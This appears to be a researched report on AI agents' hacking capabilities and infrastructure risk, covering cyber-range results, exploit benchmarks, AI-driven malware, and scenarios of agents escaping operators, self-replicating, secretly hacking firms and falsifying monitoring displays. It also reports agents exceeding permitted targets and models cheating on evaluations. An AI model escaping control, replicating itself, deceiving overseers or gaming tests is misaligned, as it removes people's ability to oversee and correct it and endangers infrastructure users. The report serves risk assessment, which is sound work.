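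Some former officials also worry about accidents. Axios' *The Big One* (2026) reports that Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command, suggested that a state that had already hacked into another country's food or water systems could lose control of an AI agent and accidentally cause an outage. The experts Axios consulted tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack, partly because states know that the United States might answer a deliberate attack with military force.

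### Agents that escape their operators

A March 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs) examines such a loss of control in more detail. To count as a HACCA, an agent must run a whole operation without supervision at the level of a serious criminal gang. The report equates that level with ten experienced hackers working for several months on a budget of up to $1 million. A HACCA would start as a tool, but if its operators could no longer direct it or shut it down, it would become an attacker in its own right.

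The report gives three ways this could happen:

- The agent departs from its instructions. In one example, an agent sent to disrupt a foreign military network spreads into civilian systems and shuts down hospitals.
- An enemy takes over the channel through which the operators send commands, and turns the agent against them.
- Several agents interact in ways nobody predicted, and together they cause outages that none of them would have caused alone.

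To survive after escaping, an agent would have to set up computers to run on, coordinate its copies, obtain money and computing power, avoid detection and keep improving as defenders responded. The report considers a lasting escape unlikely for early HACCAs because they would have to do all this while sticking to their own goals. It calls the danger from rogue agents more speculative than the danger from agents that people direct.

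The report's forecast uses time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The report's rough threshold for a HACCA is a horizon of about 192 hours, or a month of human work, at a 50% success rate. In software engineering, the best model of December 2025 had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes, and horizons were doubling about every seven months. At that rate, they would reach 192 hours in late 2028, after about 4.9 doublings. For hacking tasks, AISI had measured a horizon of 1 hour 20 minutes in 2025, with a doubling time of eight months, which would put the date in the spring of 2030.

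These dates assume that the trends continue and that the test tasks resemble real operations. The second assumption is doubtful, since an agent needs every skill involved in an operation, and the tests leave out some, such as staying hidden for months. Requiring an 80% success rate also cuts the software horizon from more than six hours to 55 minutes. But an attacker who can easily retry may not need a high success rate, and these measurements are a year old.

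Whether an escaped agent would do physical damage depends partly on its aims. In *How a Misaligned AI Would Take Power*, Ivezic (2026) says that alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, determines whether a system wants to take power, and security determines whether it can. Sceptics who doubt that an AI system would ever want power have addressed only the first question, and an agent can wreck a pump while pursuing an ordinary goal.

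### How software can act without a body

All three versions depend on software being able to move physical objects. Industrial control systems are the simplest route, because they already turn commands into movement. An AI system could also hire or deceive people. A contractor who gets a convincing email, apparently from the water company, might drive out and close a hand-operated valve that isn't connected to any network. Robots would provide more routes as they become common and hackers learn to take them over.

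But an AI that acts through machines and people is limited by what they can and will do. If it hijacks a pump, it can use only the pump's functions, and a contractor it instructs may call the office to check. Robotics is also still rudimentary, as Smith points out.

*Stuxnet, not Skynet* applies the same reasoning to human extinction. It argues that AI could kill everyone with drones, engineered viruses and hacking, without exotic technology. In its scenario, a superhuman AI system advises the company that built it, secretly hacks that company's competitors and installs copies of itself in their systems. It then persuades people to automate the economy and their armies with robots, and falsifies what their monitoring screens show, as Stuxnet did in Iran. It attacks only after this because it first needs an economy that runs without people, which the essay describes as harder to achieve than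 killing them.

One commenter replied that this "concedes the entire argument" for regulating how people use AI instead of regulating intelligence. The AI system in the story needs robot factories, drones and virus laboratories, and its plan fails if people keep control of those or if other AI systems oppose it. The commenter accepted that an AI system might persuade people to give up control, or that people might not identify the dangerous equipment in time, but denied that either follows from the system's intelligence. Another commenter thought the story worked as exploratory engineering, which shows what could happen under certain assumptions, but not as a forecast.

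The objection is strong against the extinction scenario, which depends on people handing over a great deal of machinery. It is weaker against hacking, because people connected pumps and power stations to networks long ago, and many of the owners are small and short of money. Dubber and Lazar themselves recommend protecting the equipment with separated networks, manual controls and backups that don't depend on computers. Those measures would help against a criminal, an army or an escaped agent. People can agree on them and still disagree about whether to restrict the AI systems as well.

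### Serious local harm without catastrophe

Some writers take a middle position, accepting that AI will help attackers do real damage but doubting that the damage will be catastrophic. The software engineer Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, says the risk to worry about is cheap AI hacking of brittle infrastructure, not a rogue superintelligence. He also worries that a few companies will use the fear to keep the technology to themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, seek common ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

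The attacks of summer 2026 fit this position fairly well. Sabin reports that hackers changed the water pressure in some American towns, and officials there told people to boil their water as a precaution. US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device involved in those attacks. A British power plant reportedly shut down for four days after Iran-backed hackers broke in, but the wider power supply was unaffected. These were mostly interruptions of service, the second of the five grades of harm.

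Much larger losses would be harder to cause. *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, an analysis of what AI might add to an attack on the power grid, concludes that $100 billion of damage would be far from trivial to cause by attacking infrastructure. That is ten times its estimate of the damage from NotPetya.

The main weakness of the middle position is that local failures can add up to a larger one. A town whose pumps fail can borrow repair crews and spare parts from its neighbours, but not if their pumps failed on the same night. AI agents could make simultaneous attacks easier, particularly where many towns use the same device.

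Some people in the industry expect a large attack soon. In October 2026, Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a major AI catastrophe, which they expected within 6 to 12 months. It would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, replies that cyber policy has relied on such scenarios for thirty years and treated them as evidence of the threat. This prediction does have a deadline of October 2027, but a short blackout that hurt nobody would fulfil it, so it can't settle the argument about physical harm.

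### Questions that evidence could answer

Much of the disagreement comes down to eight factual questions:

1. Can an AI agent with no inside information break into a well-defended network from start to finish?
2. Can AI systems reverse engineer unfamiliar software, find new vulnerabilities in it and write exploits and malware that work outside a test?
3. Have attackers with little skill used AI to do what only states could do before? Investigations of real intrusions can show who was responsible and how much of the work AI did.
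4. Do AI agents attack without being told to, and can they keep running when their operators try to stop them?
5. What did hackers need in order to damage equipment in the past? If they needed mainly knowledge, AI matters more than if they needed spies inside the plant or test equipment.
6. Can an AI agent learn how an unfamiliar plant works and get past its safety system, or can it only switch things on and off?
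7. How many people have cyberattacks injured or killed, and did the others escape because machines failed safely or because few attackers were able and willing to hurt them?
8. Can defenders install fixes before attackers use the flaws, and can people keep essential services going by hand if many sites fail at once?

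## Can AI systems break into a network from start to finish?

AI agents can now take over a simulated company network without human help, even one that security professionals have tried to protect. It is less certain that they could take over the network of a large working company whose security staff were watching, because researchers have barely tested that.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a hacking puzzle. The organisers hide a short piece of text, called the flag, where the player shouldn't be able to read it, such as in a file on a server whose website has a flaw. The player has to find and exploit the flaw, then hand in the flag. Scoring is simple because the text handed in either matches the flag or doesn't.

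AISI grades its tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them, with expert-level tasks typically requiring ten or more years in the field. According to AISI, the best models managed apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and began completing expert-level tasks in 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was solving 73% of the expert tasks by April 2026.

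AI has also done well in hacking contests designed for people. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 finished 25th in one of that year's hardest competitions, ahead of 93% of the human entrants and one place behind the team ranked third in the world.

Two RAND studies show how quickly the need for human skill has fallen. In the first, people with up to eight hours and chatbots from August 2025 to help them almost never solved the harder tasks. In the second, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave the same tasks to Claude Code, an agent that can run programs itself. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

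But solving a CTF is much easier than carrying out an intrusion. The player knows that a flaw exists and that the flag is nearby, while an intruder in a company network may spend hours on a server that turns out to be useless. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives CTFs' lack of realism and defensive monitoring as reasons for building whole simulated networks instead. The security company Irregular reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes.

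### The Last Ones

A cyber range tests whether an agent can do all this in sequence. The 32-step corporate attack mentioned earlier takes place in AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, which simulates a company with about 20 computers in four sections of a network. To complete the attack, an agent must take control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do all 32 steps. Testers can count the steps an agent completes, so they can tell how far it got even when it fails to finish.

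The agent starts with access to the network, as an attacker at the water company would have after the clerk opened the malicious file. The range therefore tests whether an agent can explore the network, collect passwords and move between computers, but not whether it can break in from outside.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. At a 30% success rate, ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. A real attacker might not get ten independent attempts, because a company that notices the first can change its passwords, whereas AISI can reset a range after each failure.

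A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial systems, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

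Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to seven months behind the frontier overall by AISI's estimate, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. A long run on the range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5. The gap matters because a person who has downloaded a model can often remove its safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw it. AISI doesn't know whether open-weight models will match the sudden improvement that came with Mythos Preview.

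### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was limited as evidence because its designers had deliberately left a way through a poorly defended network. A sceptic could say that the models had only found what people had put there.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulates the office network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has no planted attack route.

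OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, but they don't prove that it always succeeds.

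The typical attack took many hours but was cheap. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50. Both models formed and tested theories about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

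Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found a large improvement. The model's average success rate on the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

The Zero Energy result has two limits. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to stop the public from hacking with its models, so the test measured what the models can do without the restrictions an ordinary customer would face. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that AI can take over a network from inside, but much weaker evidence that it can get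 inside.

### Time horizons and token budgets

Once models finish a cyber range almost every time, researchers can no longer use it to tell which model is better. Time horizons let them track progress for longer.

AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate on hacking tasks. This means the model solves 80% of the tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, though the model itself may be faster or slower. A model with this time horizon might solve nearly all five-minute tasks and few two-hour tasks. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take.

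In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking doubles every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and to more than an hour and a half at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't measure exactly how much better, because its test had too few tasks that were hard enough for these models. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

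The scores also depend on how much work AISI lets a model do. Models read and write text in small chunks called tokens, and testers usually limit the tokens per attempt to control the cost. A model that reaches the limit fails, even if it was making progress. Long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit understates a model's ability on the tasks that most resemble a real intrusion.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the time horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when AISI raised its standard limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the higher limit, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. Older models tended to get stuck, and AISI notes that with a higher limit they mostly used more tokens and still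 failed.

An attacker can choose any budget, so the higher figures are the better guide to the danger. They also suggest that the March 2026 forecast puts highly autonomous hacking agents too late. If the horizon is 14 hours in July 2026 and doubles every 4.7 months, it would reach the forecast's threshold of 192 hours around the end of 2027, rather than in the spring of 2030. This calculation is rough, because even the 14-hour figure is beyond AISI's longest task and nobody knows whether the trend will continue.

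### AI agents against human testers

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared ten of these testers with several AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Each person got a student-level account and was asked to spend at least ten hours looking for vulnerabilities. The researchers gave more points for serious flaws and for those that took more skill to find and exploit.

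The best professional scored 111 points. ARTEMIS, an agent the researchers had built, came second with 95, ahead of the other nine professionals. In ARTEMIS, one model supervises others and can send them to investigate several targets at once. Existing agents scored much lower, below most of the professionals.

ARTEMIS made mistakes that a person would have avoided. It once reported that it had logged in with a default password when the website had sent it back to the login page. It struggled with graphical programs, so it missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found. But working through text commands helped it break into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their web browsers would not load the page.

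ARTEMIS's high ranking and low cost came from different versions, although the study is sometimes taken to show that AI is both better and cheaper than people. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. The $18-an-hour version came seventh overall and beat half of the professionals. Both used models from 2025 or earlier, so today's agents would probably do better.

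Finding vulnerabilities is also only part of an intrusion. The best professionals tended to use one flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS usually reported a flaw and moved on. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so Lin and colleagues tested AI on a real network without its usual defences.

Two of the other agents refused to take part, but ARTEMIS, which used the same underlying models, never refused. At least in 2025, whether AI companies' safeguards stopped a model from hacking depended partly on the software around it and how people worded the task.

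### What changes when someone is defending

The most serious objection to all these tests is that nobody was defending the networks. AISI raised this itself when it published the first Mythos Preview results. Its ranges had no security staff, and models weren't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. Zero Energy added automated security controls, but still had nobody watching and responding.

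Alarms could greatly reduce an agent's chance of finishing a long attack. If each of 32 steps had a 2% chance of alerting someone who then threw the intruder out, only about half of the attempts would finish, even if the agent never made a technical mistake. An agent that scans every computer and tries hundreds of passwords would be much less likely to finish.

Some evidence suggests that AI is improving more slowly at staying hidden than at other hacking skills. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of Irregular's tests for evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its other scores rose, some by a lot. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

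A few researchers have added AI agents to cyber ranges as defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), the defending agent starts with a full map of the network and the administrators' passwords. It checks the logs for signs of an attack and can then block connections, stop programs, change passwords, cut off computers or set up decoys.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, ran 20 such contests. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender had a 30-minute head start. The attacker won all ten contests on a simulated business network and none of the ten on a simulated military network. In each win, it took over between 2 and 12 computers. In eight of the wins, it seized the defender's tool for managing computers and used that to control the network.

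The layout of the military network may have done more than the defender to stop the AI attackers. In the group's earlier experiments, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 48 hours to take over the military network fully, but only 4 hours for the business one. The new contests lasted about six hours. Balassone and colleagues think more time would have made no difference, because the attackers had stopped trying anything new and were repeating the same scans. That may be true of Opus 4.6, which was far behind the best models on The Last Ones even in April. Nobody has published results from the same contest with GPT-6.2 Astra as the attacker. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a company that supplies AI for cybersecurity.

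The missing defenders matter more for some victims than for others. A large bank has people watching its network day and night, so a range without them is a poor guide to attacking one. A small water company may have one IT technician, who works only during the day. If GPT-6.2 Astra started a typical Zero Energy run at six on a Friday evening, it would finish before half past nine on Saturday morning. A range with automated controls and no security team may be fairly realistic for such a company.

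Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. These differences could make it easier or harder to break into than a real company network. A larger network takes longer to explore, but it has more forgotten computers and more employees who might open a malicious file. Internet access was off throughout, so the models couldn't look anything up. That was a sensible precaution, since OpenAI reports that agents had gone beyond the permitted targets in a test that AISI began in July.

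### Are the demonstrations staged?

The sceptics' complaint about planted routes was fair for The Last Ones but is much weaker for Zero Energy, where the models found a route the designers had not intended. The accidental head start helped the models, but they still had to work out the rest of the attack.

AISI doesn't sell AI or security products, so it has less reason to exaggerate than the companies that do, although it relies on AI companies for early access to their models. The success also doesn't look staged, because AISI reported every attempt, including GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, and had expected the range to remain a challenge for much longer.

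In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets a flag by exploiting a fault in the test may look better at hacking companies than it is, so researchers need to read what the model did as well as count its successes. For Zero Energy, AISI's account of the models' experiments and tools suggests real skill.

So AI can complete long attacks without people planting the route for it. Sceptics can still reasonably doubt that it could get into a well-defended company from outside and stay there while people tried to remove it. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI can get into a real company, but we can't tell from one incident how often such attempts would fail.

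In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to start some attempts outside the network and others from a foothold inside, so that it can separate the two parts of the problem. A more decisive test would copy an exercise that companies already run with human attackers. A few managers would agree to it without warning their security staff. The agent would start on the internet, knowing only the company's name, and would have to reach a particular system before the staff removed it from the network. Human professionals would attempt the same thing at similar companies, and the researchers would publish every result. If the agent succeeded about as often as the professionals, that would remove the doubt about whether AI can break into defended networks. If security staff usually caught it within the first few hours, today's ranges would be a poor guide to what AI can do to companies that have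 such staff.

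## Can AI systems reverse engineer software, write exploits and build malware?

An outside intruder needs a stolen password, a careless employee or a software flaw to break into a company's network. In 2026, the best AI models found previously unknown flaws in some of the world's most heavily checked software and wrote working exploits for some of them, sometimes without the source code. The evidence on malware is weaker. AI can write malware, and researchers have built a self-spreading program that plans its own attacks, but the samples defenders have caught so far are modest.

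An AI system can be good at one of these skills and poor at another. With a model that could only reverse engineer software, the criminal group targeting the water company could find a flaw but not exploit it.

### Reading a program without its source code

Programmers write source code with meaningful names and comments. In the water company's billing program, one line might subtract a value called "payment" from another called "balance". A compiler then translates the code into machine instructions and usually discards the comments and most of the names. The finished program still subtracts one number from another, but a reader can no longer tell that the numbers are money.

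A decompiler reverses part of this translation. It turns the machine instructions back into something like source code, but it can't recover the lost names, so it substitutes labels such as "variable 12". A human analyst works out the meaning from clues, such as a surviving error message or the order of the program's steps. A language model can use the same clues. It has learned from a great deal of code what a billing calculation or a file reader usually looks like, so it can suggest what each part does. It can then run the program to check.

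*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic used the model to look for vulnerabilities in closed-source software, whose makers keep the source code private. Mythos Preview first reconstructed plausible source code for a program. The researchers then gave it the reconstruction and the original program, and asked it to look for vulnerabilities and check its ideas against the original. They found ways to knock servers offline remotely and to gain full control of desktop computers from an ordinary account. They also found flaws in smartphone firmware, the software built into a device, that gave them full control of the phones.

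Outsiders could not check these results in April, because the makers had not yet fixed the flaws and Anthropic withheld the details. The company published digital fingerprints of two of the reports, so it can later prove that it had written them by then. The smartphone result is also weak evidence about other devices, because phones are common and well documented, while a pump controller may use a rare processor and a private file format. The Forescout test showed that Claude can succeed against industrial devices, though it needed a person's guidance.

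### What a security update reveals

Attackers can learn about a flaw from the update that fixes it. Suppose the maker of the water company's document reader releases a new version, and the only change is a check that rejects any file whose stated length doesn't match its real length. Someone who compares the two versions can see the new check and infer that the old version mishandles such files. Everyone who hasn't installed the update is still vulnerable. Security specialists call the comparison "patch diffing" and a flaw with a published fix an "N-day".

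For years, writing exploits was slow work for a small number of experts, which gave defenders time. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the fix that would have stopped it. The paper also cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit.

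Xiao and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, tested how much of that time remains. They chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. For each flaw, the model got what an attacker would have on the day of the update: the old and new versions, Microsoft's short public description, and the output of standard reverse engineering tools. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours and wrote complete exploits for eight of those, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

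Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of a company's computers and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before the first computer received the update. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and wrote a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group, so a company that uses the ratings to decide which updates can wait may be delaying the wrong ones.

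All 21 flaws let a person who can already run programs on a computer gain full control of it, so these exploits would not have got anyone into a network and would help the criminal group only after the clerk had opened the file. Microsoft also publishes the names of many functions inside Windows, which makes the reconstruction easier than for a device whose maker publishes nothing.

Attackers get an even better start with Firefox because Mozilla develops it in public. Anyone can read a fix in the source code before users receive it, and for the flaws in this study the typical wait was 19 days. Working from 18 fixes, Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. The researchers tested only the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. A real attacker would usually also have to break through the browser's other protections.

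Criminals have begun to automate the same work. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes exploit_agent, a system that Google's analysts found on a server its operator had left exposed to the internet. Google Threat Intelligence Group announced the discovery in November in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The system uses several AI models, some commercial and some running locally. It continually compares the code of popular web applications before and after each update, drafts an exploit when it finds a likely flaw, and runs the exploit with no human approval. Two months earlier, Google's analysts had said they had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system of this kind.

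The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The operator may not have used the AI-written exploits to steal the data, because the same server held ordinary tools for guessing passwords. Attackers can read the source code of many web applications, so exploit_agent's task may have been easier than Mythos Preview's work on Windows.

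Another case from the autumn shows how little time defenders may have. In late August, attackers combined two unknown flaws in PaperCut, a program many organisations use to manage printers. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers had used language models to build working exploits. Four days after the disclosure, attackers began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, and according to Riley they probably used AI to build their exploits too. In one victim's network, they gained administrator control within minutes.

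A company that installs fixes after 11 days used to be safe from an attacker who needed a month to write the exploit. If the attacker needs one day, the company is exposed for ten days. Industrial equipment is exposed for longer, because owners often can't update it until a planned shutdown. An attacker still has to find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and AI has not shortened all of those steps equally.

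### From a flaw to a working exploit

Finding a vulnerability is the first of three stages in breaking into a system, though people often talk as though it were the break-in itself. With the document reader, finding the flaw means noticing that the program never checks a file's length. The second stage is proving that the flaw matters by building a file that crashes the program, called a proof of concept. The third is writing an exploit, which here means building a file that reliably makes the program carry out the attacker's instructions. Reliability matters because a failed attempt may crash the clerk's computer and bring the IT technician to her desk.

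Modern software is designed to make the last stage hard. Operating systems shuffle the layout of their memory, so an attacker who can change something in memory may not know where to find it. Browsers run the code in web pages inside a sandbox, which keeps that code from reaching the rest of the computer. An attacker may therefore need one flaw to learn the layout, a second to change the right piece of memory and a third to escape the sandbox.

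Until 2026, most models could crash a program but couldn't turn the crash into a working exploit. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at triggering flaws but far behind at exploiting them.

| Test | Model | Flaws triggered | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Firefox fixes | Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 |
| 18 Firefox fixes | Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 |
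| 21 Windows fixes | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| 21 Windows fixes | Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |

### What Mythos Preview found

In these tests the model had a fix to work from. In the April research by Carlini and colleagues, the task was harder because nobody knew where the flaws were, or whether there were any. The researchers gave Mythos Preview a program and asked it, in about one paragraph, to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

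Anthropic reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Professional contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. But software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws when Anthropic published, so the public had to take most of the total on trust.

The flaws that Anthropic could discuss vary a lot in what they would let an attacker do:

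- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, lets anyone who can connect to a machine crash it. The attacker doesn't gain control, but repeated crashes could take a company's network down.
- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on, had survived years of automated testing. The researchers doubt that anyone could turn it into a working exploit.
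- A 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing service of FreeBSD, another operating system, gives full control of the machine to an attacker on the internet who has no password. Mythos Preview found it and wrote the exploit without help.
- In Linux, which runs much of the internet, the model found several flaws that an attacker could trigger from a distance. After several thousand scans, it still couldn't exploit any of them remotely, because Linux has several layers of protection.

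Mythos Preview did better against Linux when it started with an ordinary account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases it combined two, three or four flaws to gain full control. The researchers conclude that defences that only make attacks tedious will weaken, because a model can keep doing tedious work. They also conclude that defences will keep their value if they block an attack outright.

The searches were cheap by the standards of professional security work. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000, and turned up several dozen other findings. The successful run alone cost under $50, but that figure understates the cost of finding the flaw because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

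Opus 4.6 turned a set of Firefox flaws into exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic says that it did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, any developer that makes its models much better at programming will probably also make them better at hacking, even if it doesn't intend to.

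Some of Anthropic's engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a machine remotely, left it running overnight and had a working exploit in the morning. Such exploits used to take experts weeks. The result is weaker evidence of what criminals could do, because an engineer at an AI company knows a lot about computers and these engineers had access to a model that Anthropic kept from the public.

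### Exploit benchmarks

Anthropic sells AI and ran these experiments itself, so two tests by university researchers are a useful check. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University built *ExploitBench* (2026) from 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs the code in web pages. A model receives the vulnerable version and the fix, and a program checks how far the model gets through 16 increasingly advanced abilities, from reaching the flaw to running any code.

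*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview reached the top of the ladder for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the standard software, though one did twice with a specially built set of tools. Anthropic ran its own models in this test, but Lee and Brumley checked the results and the records of each attempt.

The publicly known exploits for one V8 flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had once discussed the approach Mythos Preview used, but rejected it as too complicated.

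*ExploitGym* (2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, and several other institutions, is much larger, with 898 fixed flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and a range of other programs. The model gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it only has to write the exploit. It has two hours to break in and retrieve a secret. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks by using the intended flaw, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also broke in on another 69 tasks through a different flaw.

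Even so, Mythos Preview failed on three quarters of the tasks, and the standard version of the test switches off some of the protections that real software has. An attacker could give the model more than two hours, which would raise the success rate, but would also face those protections. Together, the two tests suggest that by May 2026 the best model could exploit a substantial minority of the flaws it was given. Stronger models, including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have come out since, so success rates are probably higher now. Cheng and colleagues expected models as good as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

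In May, analysts at Google's GTIG announced that they had caught a criminal group with a zero-day exploit that they believed it had developed with AI (*Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, 2026). It was the first such case they had identified. The group planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks that finding it early may have prevented the attack. The case is less clear than the laboratory tests because "with AI" could mean that a model did nearly everything or that a skilled hacker asked it to tidy up the code.

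### Malware that uses AI

AI can contribute to malware in two ways. A criminal can have a model write the program and then send it to victims. That program behaves like any other malware, and the model has no further role. Or the criminal can write malware that, while running on the victim's computer, contacts a model for instructions on what to do next.

AI-written malware is hard to count because a finished program may not show whether AI wrote it. Google Cloud reports that hackers with suspected links to Russia have padded their malware with AI-generated decoy code, which makes the harmful part harder to find.

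AI use is easier to recognise in malware that queries a model while running. In late 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group described PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, the first malware families it had seen do this. Such malware can use the model to write harmful scripts as needed or to disguise its own code, which leaves less fixed code for antivirus software to recognise. Google's analysts called the technique "still nascent". In February 2026 the group also described HONESTCUE, which uses Google's Gemini model to generate code.

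By May, the model had a larger role in malware. PROMPTSPY uses it to interpret what is happening on the infected device and produce the next commands, which is closer to what a human hacker does. In November Hackread, a security news site, reported on ArcticRAT, Android malware that uses the Grok model for the simpler task of analysing stolen banking texts.

If this malware relies on a company's AI service, the company can cut off every copy's access at once by refusing its requests or closing the account. A defender may also notice an office print server sending messages to an AI company. An attacker can avoid being cut off by using an open-weight model instead.

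Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that AI agents can break into a vulnerable machine, copy an open-weight model onto it and start a new agent there. A small model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% when copying Qwen's model instead of its own.

### The Toronto worm

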